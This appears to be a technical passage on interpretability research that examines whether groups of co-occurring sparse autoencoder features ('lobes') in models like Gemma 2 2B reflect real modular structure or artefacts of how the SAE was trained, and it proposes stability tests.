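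If most of the instability is of this kind, groups should be more stable than the features in them, since both versions of the March feature would belong with the other months. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* describes work by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) that found groups of features to be remarkably stable across training runs. Neither result concerns lobes, but both make it more likely that lobes would reappear in an autoencoder trained with a new seed.

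Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, also found that weak features account for much of the disagreement between seeds. They weighted each feature in proportion to its average squared activation. They then measured the distance between two SAEs as the least total movement needed to turn one's weights into the other's, where moving weight between two features counts as a shorter move if the features fire on the same tokens. Across three small language models and two widths, the weakest features, which together held about 10% of the weight, accounted for 28% to 40% of this distance. The strongest, which held about half of the weight, accounted for only 16% to 29%.

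Spectral clustering on phi counts every feature once, however weak it is. The usual measures could therefore show a large change in the partition between seeds even if the features that account for most of the activity stayed together.

Matching features by direction also doesn't guarantee that they belong in the same lobe, because lobes group features that fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activity perfectly.

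### Features with more than one meaning

Some SAE features are polysemantic in the ordinary sense. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 9B SAE that fires on both the cookies people bake and the cookies websites store. In GPT-2 Large, one feature fires on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". The cookies feature could connect a group of food features to a group of software features even if no part of the model combines the two subjects.

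Levinson trained an SAE to avoid this mixing, with a meta-SAE alongside it that keeps trying to rebuild the SAE's decoder directions. Feature $i$ incurs the penalty

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's attempt at the direction $d_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close an attempt has to be to count. The penalty is near 1 when the meta-SAE can easily build the direction out of pieces that other features share, and near 0 when it can't. Training with this penalty separated the two kinds of cookie and the two senses of "too".

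It also changed which features fired together. In GPT-2 Large, the average magnitude of phi between features fell by 7.5%, several times the variation between ordinary SAEs with different seeds. Most pairs have a slightly negative phi, and the penalty mainly reduced the positive values, which hold groups together. So the co-occurrence graph depends partly on the training objective, even for the same layer of the same model.

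The improvement was modest. Levinson picked the best of nine settings, and some of the others made phi larger. Scores for how well descriptions fit the features rose by 7.6% on average, but only 51.6% of features improved. On Gemma 2 9B, the effects on phi were small and inconsistent. Levinson does not compare groups of features, and a 7.5% change in phi could easily leave the groups unchanged.

*Dense* features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, cause a different problem. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are a by-product of training, as many researchers had suspected. They removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's activity that the dense features span, then trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the span of an equal number of other features had no such effect, so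 dense features evidently reflect something in the model.

Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, where each feature represents one half of a single line. A co-occurrence measure will not group them. If each feature fires on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, their phi is −0.67. In blocks of 256 tokens, both will fire in nearly every block, so phi contains almost no information about how they are related.

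Some dense features also change their meaning from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where Li and colleagues found the lobes. The pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a language model which feature's examples each continuation resembled. The answer was unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. If the two features take their meaning from the context, they don't belong in any single subject lobe, though they may instead have some fixed meaning too abstract to name.

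Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 imply that dense features make up only about 0.75% of the dictionary, or roughly 120 features in an SAE with 16,000. But 120 features that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens would account for at least 12 active features on an average token, so they could have a large effect on which lobe appears most active.

Some features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others help set how confident the model's prediction is. A network would need that information whatever the subject, so we should expect such features to connect to many modules. A better SAE should not remove them, but forcing each of them into one lobe is a mistake. Researchers could leave them out, as Deng and colleagues did with common features, or let a feature belong to several groups.

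### Co-occurrence changes what an SAE learns

Counting co-occurrence assumes that the SAE has found the right features. But features that often appear together are among the hardest for an SAE to learn correctly, so the co-occurrence that the counts are supposed to measure also affects which features are counted.

*Absorption* is the most awkward case. Suppose a model represents both "starts with L" and "lion". Both should be active whenever the word "lion" occurs, which takes two SAE features. The SAE can use just one by adding the L direction to its "lion" feature and keeping "starts with L" inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but "starts with L" now has an exception that a reader wouldn't expect from its label. The two SAE features also never fire on the same token, even though the model represents both properties whenever "lion" occurs.

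The table shows how this compares with splitting and composition, and how the size of the text unit changes the effect.

| Change in the SAE | Example | Counts by token | Counts by 256-token block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, becomes separate features for its letters and digits | The new features seldom fire together | They often fire in the same block |
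| Absorption | "Lion" takes over from "starts with L" | The two never fire together on "lion" | They fire together if the block has another L word |
| Composition | "Blue square" replaces "blue" and "square" | The link between "blue" and "square" disappears | "Blue square" still fires alongside features for the rest of the text |

Counting co-occurrence over long blocks, as Li and colleagues did, avoids much of the damage caused by how the SAE divides activations into features. A small group found by counting on single tokens is more likely to have lost or gained members because of that division.

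*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives a mathematical version of the problem. It proves that an SAE with its training method will find every underlying feature, provided that certain conditions hold. Each token can contain only a few features, for example, and their directions must be nearly perpendicular. Another condition limits co-occurrence:

$$\max_{i\neq j}\; \frac{c_{ij}}{c_i} \;\ll\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

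Here $n$ is the number of underlying features, $c_i$ is the number of tokens that contain feature $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the number that contain both $i$ and $j$. The left side is the largest share of any feature's appearances that coincide with another feature's.

This condition is strict, and it almost certainly fails for any real language model. In a synthetic test with 256 underlying features, the limit on co-occurrence was one sixteenth, or about 6%, and the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. With 16,000 underlying features, the limit would be about 0.8%. Every "lion" starts with L, so that pair alone has a co-occurrence of 100%. Language has many pairs like this, such as Python and code, or Paris and France.

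The theorem gives conditions that guarantee recovery, but SAEs may still recover features from language models that don't meet them. It also covers a simplified training method, not the one used for Gemma Scope, and it requires every pair of features to stay within the limit, when most pairs in a real model could be well below it. But the pairs above the limit have no guarantee, and they include the strongest edges in a co-occurrence graph, so the graph may be least reliable where co-occurrence is strongest.

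How much this matters again depends on whether the errors cross between groups. Two features that nearly always appear together will usually belong to the same lobe, so merging them would leave the lobes unchanged. Merging is worse when two unrelated subjects happen to coincide in the text. If most of the French text came from recipes, an SAE could learn features for French cooking and have few for French or cooking alone. The graph would then show one group where the network might have two modules.

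### Directions that make any network look modular

A choice of directions can also make a network look more modular than it is. Any linear map, such as a matrix of weights $W$, has a *singular value decomposition*:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the input, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the output, and $\Sigma$ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. If we describe the input and output in these directions, each input direction affects exactly one output direction, and no two input directions affect the same one.

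This works for every matrix, even a random one. For example, suppose a random matrix has 2,304 rows and columns, the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. In its original coordinates, everything connects to everything and $Q$ is close to 0. In its singular directions, with each track as a group, $Q$ is about 0.999. The matrix has no modules in any useful sense, so the high score comes entirely from the freedom to choose directions.

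It is harder to choose directions that make a network without modules look modular when the network has several nonlinear layers. The directions that suit one layer's output also have to suit the next layer's input, and the same directions have to work for every input even though a nonlinear layer responds differently to each input. But any method that searches for directions with few interactions, such as the Local Interaction Basis, will tend to raise $Q$ whether or not the network has modules.

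The concern applies less directly to SAEs, because they are trained for sparse activity without regard to interactions. It applies more directly if someone trains several SAEs and reports the one with the most modular graph. In either case, the right baseline is the result of repeating the whole procedure, including the search for directions, on networks with random weights. If the trained network scores 0.6 and the random ones score 0.55, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence of learned structure.

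### The activity that an SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and whatever it misses has no node in the graph. Leask and colleagues measured the effect of this error for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features and about 43 active per token, which is very similar to the SAE used to find the lobes. Replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction did 98.3% less damage to the model's predictions than setting the activity to zero.

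The remaining 1.7% can still be substantial, because it is a share of the extreme damage done by setting the activity to zero. For an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Large, Levinson found that the model's loss rose by 0.087, or 2.5%, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 8% less probability.

Making the SAE wider reduces its reconstruction error only slowly. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the number of features grew 128-fold.

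On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires in the larger SAE, the smaller SAE's error averages 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. Part of the error therefore consists of whole features that the smaller SAE never learned.

The lobes could be misleading if the SAE misses more on some kinds of text than on others. For example, if it reconstructed prose better than code, the code lobe could lack features that the model relies on. Researchers could check this by measuring the reconstruction error separately for each source in The Pile.

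Missing activity is more serious in a graph of influence. If two modules affect each other mainly through activity that the SAE doesn't capture, the graph will have no edges between them and $Q$ will be too high. A simple precaution would be to add the SAE's error as an extra node and measure how strongly it affects each module.

### Subspaces instead of features

Some of these problems come from dividing activity into single directions, so a larger unit might avoid them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides representation space into perpendicular subspaces, each with dozens or hundreds of dimensions. Each subspace resembles a program variable whose value changes from token to token. One might hold the current word and another the topic.

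To find the subspaces, Huang and Hahn rotate the activity with a matrix $R$ and cut the rotated coordinates into consecutive groups. They then adjust $R$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{dist}\big(h_i^{(s)},\, h_{i^*}^{(s)}\big),$$

where $h_i^{(s)}$ is the part of token $i$'s activity that lies in subspace $s$, and $i^*$ is the token closest to it within that subspace. If a subspace holds a single variable, the points in it should bunch along a few lines, and every point will have a close neighbour. If a subspace cuts across two variables, the points spread over all their combinations and the distances grow. When two subspaces still share too much information, the method merges them.

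Lobes group features that fire in the same text, whereas a subspace holds features that exclude one another, such as "Monday" and "Friday", because the current word can't be both. Features for singular and plural subjects could share a subspace for the same reason. A rotation also loses no information about the model's activity.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on five pieces of information that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small, such as the identity of the previous word. They replaced the activity in one subspace at a time with activity from another prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The score runs from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 when a single subspace produces all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for random ones.

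The advantage over SAE features is less clear than it looks from the averages. Before adjustment for the subspaces' size and variance, the clusters of SAE features did better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose the settings for their own method.

Huang and Hahn provide separate evidence from larger models. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted facts it had learned, such as the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answered from the prompt about 60% of the time. Replacing one subspace disabled its use of the learned facts, so it always answered from the prompt, while another subspace mattered only for using information in the prompt. They found similar subspaces in Gemma 2 2B. This division into subspaces with different effects is closer to computational modularity than anything yet shown for lobes.

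Subspaces also have limits. The smallest that Huang and Hahn allowed had 32 dimensions, far too many for a variable with only a few values, and some of the subspaces they found had no clear interpretation. Their method also searches for subspaces that are as independent as possible, so finding independent ones is weak evidence of modules. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because the method did not optimise for their results.

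In layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, one subspace represented the topic of the text. If Gemma has a similar subspace, it could hold the network-wide signal for code, and the lobes could be groups of features that correspond to different values in that subspace.

### Whether a partition survives another SAE

The most direct way to test how much the lobes depend on the SAE is to rebuild them from other SAEs. Researchers could keep the model, layer and text fixed and change the SAE's width, seed, sparsity or architecture one at a time. The public collection for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B already includes SAEs with several levels of sparsity and more than one width, but a new seed or architecture would require training new SAEs.

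Comparing only the features that have a counterpart in both SAEs would make the lobes look too stable, because it would leave out the features that changed. It would be fairer to run both SAEs on the same blocks of text, calculate phi between every feature in one and every feature in the other, and assign each feature in the new SAE, with or without a counterpart, to the original lobe with which it has the highest average phi. Adjusted mutual information, which Li and colleagues used to compare lobes with directions, would show how well this assignment agrees with the lobes obtained from the new SAE alone. Weighting features by their activity would show whether any disagreement comes mainly from weak ones.

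The score needs a ceiling, because lobes will change somewhat even with the same SAE. Researchers could get one by building lobes twice from the same SAE, once from each half of the documents. They should also repeat the comparison on several kinds of text. Suvorikova and colleagues found that, in a tiny story-writing model, SAEs with different seeds disagreed slightly more on stories with family words than on stories with animal words, although larger models showed no clear difference.

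The division between code and prose would probably survive all four changes, because code differs so much from prose that almost any set of features would reveal it. A partition into 50 groups would be a harder test. If it scored 0.70 between halves of the text and 0.65 between seeds, the choice of SAE would hardly matter, but if the score between seeds were only 0.20, most of the boundaries between groups would depend on the SAE's random initialization.
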